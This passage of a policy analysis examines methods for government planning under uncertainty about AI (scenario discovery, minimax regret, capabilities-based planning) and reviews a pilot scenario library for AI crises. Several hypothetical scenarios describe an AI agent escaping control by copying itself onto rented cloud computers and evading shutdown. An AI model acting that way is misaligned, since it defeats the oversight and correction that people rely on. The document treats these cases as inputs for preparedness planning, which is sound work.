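The search in the fifth step is called scenario discovery. *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applies it to water management in California, using statistics to pick out the futures that mattered most to the decision. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) presents free software for the search. Bryant says its purpose is to find sets of conditions that may lead to unacceptable results, so that officials can hedge against them.

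The result is usually a "box", a range of values for each of a few uncertain factors. In the invented example, the box might contain every future in which open-weight models are less than six months behind the best closed ones and agents cause at least two serious incidents a year. Officials can name those conditions, write a story about them and use them as a scenario.

Two percentages show how well a box describes the failures. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the box, and density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. Suppose a policy fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and a box holds 180 futures, of which 150 are failures. Its coverage is 150/200, or 75 per cent, and its density is 150/180, or 83 per cent. Only 20 per cent of the full set are failures, so failures are about four times as common under the conditions that define the box.

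Improving one percentage usually makes the other worse:

| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 60 | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Medium | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Wide | 400 | 190 | 95% | 48% |

A ministry that planned only for the narrow box would miss 140 of the 200 failures. If it planned for the wide box, it would spend money on many futures in which the original policy would have worked. The medium box still leaves out 50 failures, so analysts remove the futures inside it and search the rest for a second box.

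A common algorithm for this is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which starts with a box containing all the futures and repeatedly cuts a thin slice from its edge, keeping the part where failures are most concentrated. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to the EMA Workbench software package, runs PRIM with settings that match Bryant and Lempert's original 2010 work. The data contain 882 runs, of which 89 are of interest. The first box PRIM reports contains 45 runs, all of them of interest, so its density is 100 per cent but its coverage is only 51 per cent. It also restricts six factors at once, which is more than most ministers could keep in mind. Analysts therefore often accept lower density to get a box with two or three conditions.

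PRIM can also find patterns that arise only by chance. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) notes this tendency to overfit and recommends statistically testing each condition that defines a box. Analysts then discard any box with a condition that fails.

### A water plan in 200 futures

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water wholesale to a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 it adopted a long-range plan to increase its use of groundwater by 75 per cent and of recycled water by 600 per cent. The plan did not account for climate change. Two years later, RAND helped the agency re-examine the plan, as Lempert and colleagues recount in their 2013 summary.

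The analysts ran the plan through 200 futures up to 2030, varying six uncertain factors. The agency counted a future as a failure if the plan and any water shortages together cost at least 20 per cent more than its best estimate. The plan failed in 120 of the 200 futures.

Three conditions explained most of the trouble: rainfall dropped by at least 10 per cent, the amount of rain reaching the aquifers dropped by at least 3 per cent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The plan was vulnerable only if all three happened together, so a planner who tested one change at a time could have missed the problem.

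The agency then compared ways to improve the plan:

| Plan | Futures in which it fails, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Original 2005 plan | About 120 |
| Original plan, with a review every five years and corrective action if the gap between supply and demand grows too large | About 30 |
| The same reviews, plus more recycling and more water stored for dry years | 25 |

The agency chose the last of these. Adopting every available improvement at the start would have removed almost all the failures but would have been harder to carry out. The analysts ranked the plans by difficulty because they had no better data on costs.

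The 2013 summary reports that the method helped win support even from ratepayers who doubted climate change. They only had to accept that the plan would be expensive if the region became drier. However, the people who developed the method wrote the summary. It is good evidence that an agency changed its plan, but it does not show that the region's water later became cheaper or more reliable. The 120 failures do not mean there was a 60 per cent chance of failure, because nobody had established how likely each future was.

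The method also applies to defense planning. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) used it to plan a mix of munitions and found one strategy that was robust over a wide range of futures.

### Regret and three AI policies

A failure threshold divides futures into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Regret also shows how much better a government could have done. If V(p,s) is the value of policy p in future s, the regret is:

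R(p,s) = V(best,s) − V(p,s)

The "best" policy is the available policy that does best in that future. When outcomes are measured as losses, a policy's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss of any available policy in the same future.

Suppose a government is considering three AI policies. It could test models before release, combine those tests with an incident-response team, or require a licence to train models with very large amounts of computing power. The table gives invented losses in billions of pounds in four futures, with regrets in brackets. Each loss includes the cost of the policy and any benefits the policy prevents, so licensing looks expensive when AI progress is slow.

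| Policy | Slow progress | Open-weight spread | Agent incident | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release testing | 1 (0) | 8 (3) | 9 (5) | 20 (11) | 11 |
| Testing plus incident response | 3 (2) | 5 (0) | 4 (0) | 17 (8) | 8 |
| Compute licensing | 7 (6) | 7 (2) | 5 (1) | 9 (0) | 6 |

The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage described, selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that policy is licensing, whose largest regret is the £6 billion the government would have spent unnecessarily in the slow future. The other two policies have their largest regrets in the take-off future.

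If officials leave out the take-off scenario, the largest regrets become 5 for release testing, 2 for testing plus incident response and 6 for licensing. Testing plus incident response is now clearly the best option, and licensing drops from first to last. The losses in the other three futures have not changed, so the ranking changed only because officials left out a scenario. In a foresight exercise, the vote that fills the last place in the scenario set could change the choice of policy in the same way.

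### Other decision rules

Which policy looks best also depends on the rule used to choose it. Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means looking for a policy that is good enough by a fixed standard, in this case one that keeps losses below a set limit in as many futures as possible. If the limit is £5 billion, testing plus incident response meets it in three of the four futures and each of the other policies in only one. If the limit is £9 billion, licensing meets it in all four and each of the others in three.

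Another option is to divide regret by what the best policy achieves in the same future. In 2003 Lempert and colleagues explained the appeal of this "relative regret" by noting that falling $100 short of the best result matters more if that result is $200 than if it is $1 million. With the losses above, though, relative regret favours release testing. Its loss is never more than 2.25 times the smallest possible loss in the same future, whereas licensing loses seven times the smallest possible in the slow future.

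| Rule | Winner with all four futures | Winner without take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest maximum regret | Licensing | Testing plus incident response |
| Smallest maximum loss | Licensing | Testing plus incident response |
| Lowest average loss | Licensing, narrowly | Testing plus incident response |
| Loss of £5 billion or less in the most futures | Testing plus incident response | Testing plus incident response |
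| Smallest maximum relative regret | Release testing | Release testing |

Each policy ranks first under at least one rule, so an adviser who already prefers a policy could look for a rule that supports it. A government can prevent this by choosing the rule before it sees the losses, or by publishing the results under several rules. Either way, officials should have a reason for the rule they use. Minimising the largest loss suits a government that could not recover from a disaster. Relative regret makes little sense here, because it ranks an avoidable loss of £2 billion in the slow future as worse than one of £11 billion in take-off.

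### The lack of a trusted model

The Californian analysts could base their model on knowledge of how water moves through rivers and aquifers. Nobody has a comparable model of how a licensing law would change the losses from AI, and running a bad model 1,000 times would not correct its errors.

Defenders of the method reply that the model only has to work out what follows from each set of assumptions, not predict what will happen. The 2003 book allows much simpler tools than a full simulation, such as rules that capture expert knowledge or a look-up table. The licensing example is a look-up table with 12 entries. Mengesha and colleagues apply the principles of Robust Decision Making to AI crises. They use their own ratings of how useful each government action would be in each scenario, and hope to replace these with ratings from a large panel of experts.

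This reply justifies using the method to check an argument, but such a table contains only the beliefs of the people who filled it in, so officials should vary the losses as well as the futures. If testing plus incident response lost £14 billion in take-off instead of £17 billion, its largest regret would be £5 billion, and it would beat licensing. Nobody could measure that loss precisely enough to distinguish the two figures. A ministry that reported only "licensing is the robust choice" would hide how easily the result changes.

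A small table also contains too few futures for a scenario discovery algorithm to search. To produce 1,000 futures, analysts need at least a few equations, such as one linking the lag of open-weight models to the number of capable attackers. They can try several versions of each equation over a very wide range of values. This may still reveal a dangerous combination that people had not considered, as it did for the water agency. But the coverage and density percentages would describe the equations, so officials would need other evidence before treating them as facts about AI.

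### Equal weights

Averaging the losses in the example weights the four futures equally, which in effect gives take-off a 25 per cent chance, far more than some experts would accept. Licensing then has an average loss of £7 billion, and testing plus incident response has one of £7.25 billion.

The result can change without any new evidence. Suppose the foresight unit splits slow progress into two versions, one with a shortage of chips and one with a shortage of data, each with the same losses as before. Take-off is now one of five futures. The average loss is still £7 billion for licensing but falls to £6.4 billion for testing plus incident response, which becomes the better choice. The same problem can arise with 1,000 computer runs, because the analysts decide how many to place in each part of the range.

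One defence is that analysts run a policy through many futures to find out where it fails, which doesn't require an average. For that purpose, a future matters whether it appears once or fifty times. Minimax regret is also unaffected by duplicates, since splitting the slow future in two doesn't change any policy's largest regret. But coverage, density and the number of futures in which a policy fails all depend on how many times each future is counted. Analysts who publish those figures should check whether sampling the futures differently would change them.

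### Rules that one extreme case can decide

Minimax regret considers only each policy's worst case, so duplicate scenarios don't distort it. For the same reason, take-off decides the result in the example whether its chance is one in three or one in a million. The 2003 book acknowledges this problem and lists others that Savage had noticed. The rule ignores how many people hold a view, so a single adviser's extreme future counts as much as one that everybody expects. People can also manipulate the outcome by misrepresenting their beliefs.

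The ranking can even depend on policies that nobody wants. Without the take-off future, release testing has a largest regret of 5 and licensing has 6. Suppose we add a subsidy for cyber defence that loses £9 billion in the slow future, £9 billion after an agent incident and nothing in the open-weight future. The best result in the open-weight future is now a loss of zero, so the largest regret rises to 8 for release testing and 7 for licensing. Adding the subsidy puts licensing ahead of release testing, even though the subsidy's own largest regret is 8, as bad as any on the list.

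In Robust Decision Making, which does not depend on this rule, Lempert and colleagues look for policies with fairly small regret across many futures and different measures of success. They also describe where the chosen policy would do badly. Analysts often count the futures in which a policy's regret stays below a set limit, which reduces the influence of any one case.

Two parts of their advice are in tension, however. Including doubtful futures does little harm when analysts are searching for weaknesses, but it can do a lot of harm when they choose a policy by its worst case. Analysts should therefore examine any future that decides the result. In the example, officials would ask whether take-off could happen before 2030, whether licensing would reduce the damage by as much as assumed in the table, and whether other countries would have to adopt licensing too. If the future passes these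 checks, they should not remove it just because it is extreme.

### Putting probabilities back

Critics of unweighted futures can argue that a government can't avoid probabilities, because its choice of policy implies them. If the three other futures are equally likely, licensing has the lowest expected loss only when the chance of take-off is above about 23 per cent. Dividing the remaining probability differently can move that threshold to anywhere between about 11 and 35 per cent. A minister who chooses licensing to minimise expected loss is therefore acting as though the chance of take-off were at least about 11 per cent.

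Forecasts also contain useful evidence. Sarma and colleagues find a predictive signal in trends in computing power, the money that informed investors put at risk, and the regular improvement in performance with scale. A planner who gives a take-off in 2027 the same weight as one in 2035 ignores that evidence. Unlike a list of conditions under which policies fail, probabilities also help a minister divide a budget between threats.

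The opposing argument is that a precise forecast can mislead people more than having none. Lempert (2025) argues in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that searching for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. The 2013 summary describes an example from the American debate about terrorism insurance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress promised to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. In 2007 it had to decide whether to renew the programme, and members wanted to know whether it saved taxpayers money.

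The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the programme would be costly, assuming that without it a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND's analysts varied 17 uncertain factors over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay. The programme saved taxpayers money across a very wide range of both. Assuming almost any compensation above zero would have reversed the agencies' conclusion. Congress renewed the programme, and Lempert and colleagues say their analysis contributed significantly to the debate.

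The analysts still used probability. They took an insurance modelling firm's estimate of the chance of a large attack and varied it to show members of Congress how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the decision. The 2003 book recommends the same test, and suggests bringing in probabilities late, when only a few uncertainties still matter. The percentages for licensing are an example. Sarma and colleagues, who approach the question from forecasting, similarly want officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimise a policy around a single figure. Mengesha and colleagues note that anyone who trusts a forecast can easily add weights to their scenarios.

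Officials can publish the threshold for the chance of take-off and ask a range of experts whether they think the true chance is above or below it. If all the estimates are above 35 per cent, or all are below 11 per cent, the experts' disagreement doesn't affect whether to choose licensing.

A policy can change the chances of the futures it is tested in. A strict American licensing law might make take-off less likely, while a British one might have almost no effect on its likelihood. The table treats the futures as outside the government's control, so it leaves out any benefit of preventing take-off. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for a similar reason. A forecast that some event has a 20 per cent chance is of little use to a minister unless forecasters also estimate how that chance would change under different policies.

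### Looking for a better option

When the choice between two policies depends on a disputed probability, the government can take the last step of the method and design another policy. Suppose it adopts testing plus incident response and also passes a licensing law that ministers can activate only if AI progress accelerates sharply. Preparing the law raises the loss in the slow future from £3 billion to £4 billion. Activating it in a take-off cuts the loss from £17 billion to £11 billion. The loss would be lower still if licensing had been in force from the beginning.

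Across all four futures, this standby policy has a largest regret of 3, half that of licensing. Without take-off its largest regret is still 3, only 1 more than for testing plus incident response. Leaving out take-off still changes which policy ranks first, but the mistake is now much less serious. If the other three futures are equally likely, the standby policy also has the lowest expected loss for any chance of take-off between about 5 and 50 per cent. Two experts who put the chance at 10 and 40 per cent would disagree about immediate licensing, but both could support the standby law.

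These gains depend on activating the law in time. If ministers needed a year to recognise the acceleration and start issuing licences, the loss in take-off could again be close to £17 billion, even though the government had paid for the law.

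## From scenarios to what a government must be able to do

To use a standby licensing law, a government needs people who can spot an acceleration in AI progress and staff who can judge a licence application. Capabilities-based planning starts from practical needs like these. Officials work out what the state would have to do in each of a varied set of scenarios, then invest first in the response capabilities that help in many scenarios or that nothing else could replace.

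### Planning without a named enemy

The method comes from defence. In threat-based planning, a ministry chooses an enemy and a war, such as an invasion of a particular ally, and buys the forces to win it. *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (Davis, 2002) set out how the US Department of Defense could change its analysis to support capabilities-based planning, in which planners look for military capabilities that suit a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces them to choose.

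According to Bennett, Davis and colleagues (2003), the Pentagon had adopted the approach by January 2003. One of its six new goals was to get American forces into distant regions where an enemy tries to keep them out, and to sustain them there. Planners can work out how many ships and refuelling aircraft they would need to do this in several regions without deciding which country they will fight.

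Planners still need concrete opponents to plan against, because a navy that prepares for "conflict" in general has no way to decide how many missiles to buy. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005), a review of planning methods, blames the failings of the older approach more on its reliance on single scenarios than on its use of threats. A navy that tests its fleet against five different enemies gets most of the benefit of capabilities-based planning.

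American strategy later returned to named adversaries. The Hill's *Pentagon drops latest National Defense Strategy* reports that the 2018 strategy was the first in decades to focus on China and Russia instead of violent extremist groups, and that the 2022 version kept this focus. The focus probably changed because the main threat had become clearer. Planners who know their opponent can count its missiles and measure the distance to its coast, and a force designed for any enemy may be too small for a particular large one. The change does not show that capabilities-based planning had failed. AI planners are closer to the position of American defense planners in 2002, because they don't yet know which threat will matter most.

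### Fifteen scenarios and 36 capabilities

The fullest civilian example began in December 2003, when a presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to develop a national preparedness goal covering every kind of large emergency. *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes how DHS developed the goal.

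The department started with the 15 National Planning Scenarios, written by the White House's Homeland Security Council. Twelve were terrorist attacks, including a nerve-agent attack, food contamination and a cyberattack. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The council left out industrial accidents and floods, the most frequent natural disaster in the United States. It excluded emergencies that responders already had well-tested capabilities to handle, and those that would require the same capabilities as one of the 15 scenarios. Officials concentrated on consequences and did not rank the scenarios by risk, because they considered terrorism too uncertain for that.

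DHS then listed every task that people would have to do in the 15 scenarios, more than 1,600 in all. With state and local responders, it picked out about 300 that were critical, for example because they would save lives, and grouped these into 36 "target capabilities". In the pandemic scenario, the critical tasks included giving immunisations and controlling the release of public information. One of the capabilities was mass prophylaxis, which means getting preventive treatment to everyone affected in time to stop them dying.

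Mengesha and colleagues argue that the 12 terrorism scenarios skewed this list. GAO's analysis suggests that the effect was limited, because 30 of the 36 capabilities applied to all kinds of emergencies. DHS estimated that responders would have to perform about 80 per cent of the tasks whatever the scenario. One expert told the auditors that the attack on the Pentagon in 2001 had required the familiar routines for a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and a crowd.

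The bias was concentrated in the other six capabilities. All five capabilities for preventing emergencies concerned terrorism. The description of the sixth, protecting critical infrastructure, mentioned only terrorist attacks, although many of its tasks would also help against natural disasters. For instance, stricter building codes and zoning rules reduce flood damage.

Spending was much less balanced than the list. In the 2005 financial year, Congress gave almost $2.4 billion to three grant programmes for terrorism preparedness and about $960 million to programmes for all hazards. GAO asked police, fire and other emergency departments whether federal training, exercises and grants focused on all hazards, and 31 of the 39 that answered said no. The sample was not representative, but their answers are consistent with the budget. Officials preferred equipment they could use every week, and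 one wanted to keep it from "rotting on the shelf".

The scenarios were only partly responsible for this. Congress had written terrorism into the laws behind the three largest programmes, and the president had asked for special emphasis on it in the directive. A ministry could draw up a balanced list of AI response capabilities and still spend most of its money on whichever threat had frightened legislators.

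### Katrina and the end of the 15 scenarios

Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, the same month GAO released its report. The government had already identified both the threat and the city. A major hurricane was one of the 15 scenarios, and the president's homeland security adviser had received a detailed briefing in early 2004 on what such a storm would do to New Orleans.

Its preparations had not allowed for the scale of the disaster. In a later report on the military response, GAO found that planners had not used lessons from earlier catastrophes to fully work out which military capabilities a new one would require. The National Response Plan made little distinction between the armed forces' role in a small regional disaster and in a catastrophic one.

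DHS had published only an interim version of its goal that spring and did not expect to finish implementing it until late 2008, so Katrina was not a fair test of the new system. But it did show that a scenario achieves little until someone has trained the people and bought the equipment needed to respond to it.

The White House responded with 125 recommendations, starting with a 90-day review of the response plan. Weitz (2006) argued that Katrina should become the new standard for judging planning scenarios, grants and exercises. That would have corrected the neglect of natural disasters but repeated the habit of planning around the most recent shock. DHS kept the scenarios. Its nationwide review of disaster plans recommended using the target capabilities as a common reference and the scenarios as a source of detailed planning assumptions, according to Campus Safety's *DHS Releases Review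 of Nationwide Catastrophic Event Preparedness*.

In 2011 President Obama replaced the system. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive 8* (2011) called for general plans for any emergency, with annexes for threats that have unusual requirements. A list of "core capabilities" replaced the target capabilities. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) guide *National Preparedness System as defined by PPD-8* lists 32 of them. The new system also added mitigation, which reduces the damage a disaster can do, to the existing aims of prevention, protection, response and recovery. Measures such as flood-resistant building codes fit clearly under this new aim.

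Local governments also gained more freedom to define the threats they face. This helps a coastal town that worries more about storms than nerve gas, but it works less well for AI because town officials are unlikely to list an emergency that no town has experienced. The directive also tells planners to prepare for the threats that pose the greatest risk, which requires the judgements about likelihood that the 15 scenarios had avoided.

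### A scenario library for AI crises

Mengesha and colleagues adapted capabilities-based planning to AI in an August 2026 pilot study. They cover loss of control, concentration of power, biological misuse and cyberattacks, but not job losses. For each of these classes of threat, they define three yes/no questions and look for a scenario to match every combination of answers, so that no one kind of story dominates.

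| Threat class | First question | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is access to the AI system concentrated? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the actor authorised to use AI in this way? | Does the AI system act without human approval? |
| Biological misuse | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the actor authorised to use AI in this way? | Is access to the AI system concentrated? |
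| Cyberattack | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is access to the AI system concentrated? | Does the AI system act without human approval? |

Three yes/no questions give eight combinations of answers for each class, or 32 in total. The library has 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both figures), so a few combinations have no scenario. Where several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose a more severe one.

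The questions produce scenarios that planners might otherwise miss. For example, the combination "unintended and authorised" leads planners to consider a licensed laboratory that follows an AI system's advice and accidentally creates a more dangerous virus. Most people picture a biological attack by a terrorist, which is intended and unauthorised.

The team then listed 65 response capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target. "Contain" and "computing power", for example, combine to mean cutting off the computers on which a dangerous AI system runs. Raters assess each response capability in each scenario. They begin with yes/no questions, which the team calls gates:

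- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for this response capability? If it doesn't, the rater stops here.
- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it because no realistic substitute exists?

Raters also score each measure's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. For effectiveness, 1 means the measure is no better than doing nothing, and 3 means it changes the course of the crisis. For side effects, 1 means it takes only money and effort, and 3 means it causes harm that lasts for years or falls on people whom the crisis hardly threatened. Separate scores keep a powerful but destructive measure from looking the same as a weak but harmless one.

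The scores depend on when the government acts, so raters divide each scenario into points in time. They look for the earliest point at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know to act, and the action could still reach its target. Suppose an AI agent copies itself onto rented cloud computers on Monday, its developer notices on Wednesday, and investigators identify the accounts on Friday. Raters should judge a shutdown order as if ministers gave it on Friday, by which time the agent may have moved again.

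### Calculating a no-regret score

In this scheme, a no-regret measure is one that helps in many scenarios without doing serious harm. Its score is the share of scenarios in which it is applicable, is rated at least 2 for effectiveness and is rated no more than 2 for side effects. The measure is not compared with the best alternative, so "no-regret" here does not mean zero regret as in the policy tables.

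The ratings below are invented. In each cell, the first number is effectiveness and the second is side effects.

| Scenario | Lead agency named in advance | Power to shut down cloud accounts | Regional internet cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent copies itself onto rented cloud computers | 2, 1 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| A gang uses AI to lock hospital records | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Terrorists release a virus designed with AI | 2, 1 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
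| **No-regret score** | **3 of 3** | **1 of 3** | **0 of 3** |

The lead agency passes in every scenario. The shutdown power passes only against the escaped agent, because the gang can quickly move to another cloud company. Cutting off a region's internet would help in two scenarios, but it fails in both because it does too much damage to everyone else.

Officials can apply other rules to the same ratings. If they count only measures that change the course of a crisis without severe side effects, the shutdown power scores 1 of 3 and the lead agency scores zero. If they allow no side effects beyond money and effort, the lead agency scores 3 of 3 and the others score zero. Another rule counts the scenarios in which a measure is effective and necessary. A stricter version considers only the worst scenarios, which suits a government that wants insurance against extinction or something close to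 it.

None of these rules accounts for whether a government could improvise the measure, so officials have to check that separately. A cabinet secretary could name a lead agency within an hour of a crisis starting, although the agency would do better with practice. Parliament would probably need weeks to pass a shutdown law, so the law might deserve attention first even though its no-regret score is lower.

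### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 response capabilities, none more than twice, and the raters were members of the research team. They call the results illustrative. Rating all 65 in 28 scenarios would require 1,820 assessments from each rater, with up to five answers in each. They also tried using language models as raters, but their ratings would need checking against experts' ratings before a government could rely on them.

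Coordination, meaning mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures. Under that rule, containing deployed AI systems ranked highest, qualifying in 32 per cent of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent.

The team suggests that a government could therefore start on coordination before it has settled how much risk to accept. The advice is sensible, but a rule that favours broadly useful measures with few side effects will rank coordination highly in almost any set of scenarios, because almost every crisis requires agencies to work together and doing so rarely harms anyone. The ranking can't show how much coordination would achieve when no agency has the power to stop the AI system.

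The most worrying result came from the loss-of-control scenarios, in some of which 12 of the 13 response capabilities were both useful and impossible to replace. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a single gap would make the whole response fail, so a government with most of the capabilities might be no better off than one with none.

That conclusion depends heavily on the yes/no gate. A team that can find an escaped agent's copies but can't remove them has not ended the crisis, but it can tell hospitals and power companies which networks to disconnect. A yes/no answer doesn't record this partial success. If the full study estimated how much worse the outcome would be without each response capability, officials could see whether buying half of them was worthwhile.

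The pilot also compared what the scenarios required with what a competent government could improvise. The gap was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, but 38 per cent for biological misuse and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. This fits what governments already have. Public health agencies and cyber-defence centres exist, but nobody runs a comparable service for AI systems that act on their own. However, the percentages are based on a few people's opinions about capabilities that no state has used.

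Scenarios within a threat class differed from one another about as much as the classes differed from each other. If that holds in a larger study, a government that gives each class to one department and asks it to plan for one typical case will miss a lot. For example, an accident in an authorised laboratory may have more in common with an industrial accident than with a terrorist attack.

One scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", required none of the rated capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues think either their list has a gap or an emergency response cannot solve the problem. The second explanation is plausible, because a company or state might win such a race without breaking any law or causing sudden damage. In that case, competition law or limits on executive power may work better than a crisis team.

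### Plans for a single threat

Other researchers have gone deeper into fewer scenarios. In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published *Preparing for AI security incidents*. A month later, RAND argued for planning how to respond to a loss of control and outlined how to start. In 2024, Wasil, Smith and colleagues had examined whether the US federal government could detect and respond to AI-related threats to national security. Their study is now mainly of historical interest because it predates most of the growth in AI agents' capabilities.

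A large table of ratings can't replace studies of single threats or hand-picked scenarios, though Mengesha and colleagues criticise existing work for covering only these. In their scheme, "contain computing power" is one of 65 entries. To carry it out, a government needs a duty officer, a list of people to call at each cloud company, and a law that lets the officer order a shutdown at any hour. Writers can only work out such details by following one crisis closely from beginning to end.

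A department with only a loss-of-control plan would be little help if a gang locked hospital records. The American arrangement of 2011 suggests how to combine the two approaches. A general plan for AI crises could set out who leads, who informs the public and how to reach the companies and allied governments. Annexes could then cover what each threat specifically requires. If improvising is hardest in a loss-of-control crisis, as the pilot suggests, that annex should come first.

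The general plan would cost little to begin. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each class of crisis and check which working relationships they already have with AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. Research they cite from Chatham House, a British think tank, found that officials built such relationships during the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, rather than beforehand.

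New laws make this preparation more urgent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. These laws depend on someone in government being able to understand a report and act on it. An official who receives a warning about an escaped agent outside working hours needs to know whom to contact.

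### The British National Capabilities Assessment

Britain already uses its National Capabilities Assessment to check whether it could cope with the emergencies on its risk register. The Cabinet Office reports that the 2026 review covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated team challenged the findings, with support from the Government Office for Science. The Cabinet Office says it is dealing with the "systemic findings" but has not published them, so outsiders can't tell which of the 23 capabilities were found weak.

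Officials have also assessed local emergency services. They began in September 2024 with evacuation and shelter, community resilience and local coordination, then moved on to subjects such as cyberattacks, telecoms and floods. The results helped departments find gaps between national plans and local ones. A similar comparison for AI might show that a national plan relied on police forces to seize servers when no force had staff who knew how.

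Mengesha and colleagues call the UK government's National Security Risk Assessment, which covers acute risks, the only current British means of preparing for sudden AI emergencies. Officials test the 23 response capabilities against assumptions drawn from the assessment, and the government promised in its 2025 action plan that a lead department will plan for every risk in it. But the assessment has no entry for an emergency that starts with an AI system, so officials can currently do little to prepare for one this way.

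The Cabinet Office could change this without waiting for a new register entry. It could ask the people responsible for the 23 existing response capabilities what they would do in a few scenarios from Mengesha and colleagues' library. Some would probably find that their plans work, while others might find that they need a legal power or technical skill that none of the 23 includes.

### When the scenario library is biased

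The mix of scenarios in the library affects the no-regret scores of some response capabilities much more than others. Suppose officials add two more escaped-agent scenarios to the invented table, with the same ratings as the first. The shutdown power's score rises from 1 of 3 to 3 of 5. If they add two virus scenarios instead, it falls to 1 of 5. The lead agency scores 5 of 5 either way.

The American list followed the same pattern. Search and rescue and medical care would have appeared on almost any list, but the prevention section covered only counterterrorism because nearly all the scenarios were attacks. A ministry can therefore rely on a slightly biased scenario library to identify general response capabilities, but it should be much more careful when deciding which specialised capabilities to buy or leave out.

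Mengesha and colleagues preferred severe scenarios for their library, which made dramatic measures look more useful than they would in milder crises. In a rough first check, every scenario could happen in at least two of the Government Office for Science's five future worlds, but most were hard to place in Slow Burn, where AI progress slows. A government that expects slow progress would need more scenarios about ordinary criminals and unreliable products.

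The results for the worst cases are the most fragile, because only seven scenarios count as existential and the team had not finished rating the severity of the cyber scenarios. The team found that existential scenarios add only one type of measure to the list, which is containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. This gives a minister a short, specific list of capabilities to acquire, but a few changed ratings could alter it.

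Officials can test for these problems with little effort by recalculating the ranking without each threat class in turn, and then without the most severe scenarios. A response capability that stays near the top each time is a safe early investment. If another drops sharply when one class is removed, ministers should know that its high rank depends on that class and decide whether that threat alone justifies the cost.

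### Needing a response capability and having it

A list of the capabilities a government needs doesn't show which ones it already has. Three years after DHS produced its target capabilities, GAO's *Emergency Management* found that the department still had not completed an inventory of federal response capabilities. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2009) found that FEMA had made progress but that its planning, exercises and assessments were incomplete.

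Measuring what a government can already do is harder than listing what a scenario requires, because the people who know most about a service also have reasons to misreport it. A department may exaggerate its readiness to avoid criticism or understate it to get a grant. DHS planned to rely extensively on self-reports from states and cities. GAO noted that, without comparable standards for emergency services, it had been difficult to tell whether billions of dollars in grants had improved the services' performance.

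Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave this part out. Their ratings assume a generally competent government, and they recommend separate audits for each country. They also treat the American target capabilities list as current, although the United States replaced it with the core capabilities after 2011. Anyone adapting their method there would have to start from the newer list.

The audits could give quite different results for countries with identical needs, because a government can cut off computing power more easily when the computers are on its own territory. Britain could pass an excellent shutdown law and still depend on American officials and companies if an agent's copies were running in Virginia. In that case, the useful capability for Britain might be an agreement with the United States that both sides have practised using.

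An exercise would show sooner than a questionnaire whether a government has a response capability. Officials could choose a harmless test program running on a foreign cloud service, ask the responsible team to have it stopped, and time how long that takes. If it takes nine days, the government lacks the capability in practice, even if its plans list it.

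## How a government can tell that its threat model is wrong

Response capabilities that help in many crises partly protect a government from planning mistakes. Its specialised measures still depend on particular threat models, so officials need to notice when a threat model is wrong while they have time to change it. They can do this by tracking chosen indicators, studying real incidents and running exercises.

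### Assumptions, signposts and triggers

The invented ministry that hired forty testers assumed that an AI model can hurt nobody outside the company before its release. Nobody had written that assumption down, so checking it was nobody's job. To monitor it, the ministry would need to do five things:

1. Write the assumption down in a form that evidence could contradict.
2. Choose a signpost, an indicator that would change if the assumption were failing.
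3. Set a trigger, the value of the signpost at which an agreed action or review starts.
4. Name the person who must act and say what they must do.
5. Schedule a review that takes place even if no trigger has been reached.

The monitoring plan might look like this:

| Assumption | Signpost | Trigger | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can't hurt outsiders before release | Incidents during testing or training | One confirmed break-in at an outside organisation | Head of testing reviews the programme within 30 days |
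| AI can't complete software projects that take people several weeks | Independent tests on long projects | AI completes such projects on its own | Chief scientist reviews the planning scenarios |
| People still do most AI research | Share of research automated at leading companies | More than 50 per cent | Chief scientist reviews the planning scenarios |

Sarma and colleagues suggested the triggers in the last two rows. They proposed that, if either occurs, planners should revise the assumptions behind scenarios in which advanced AI arrives late.

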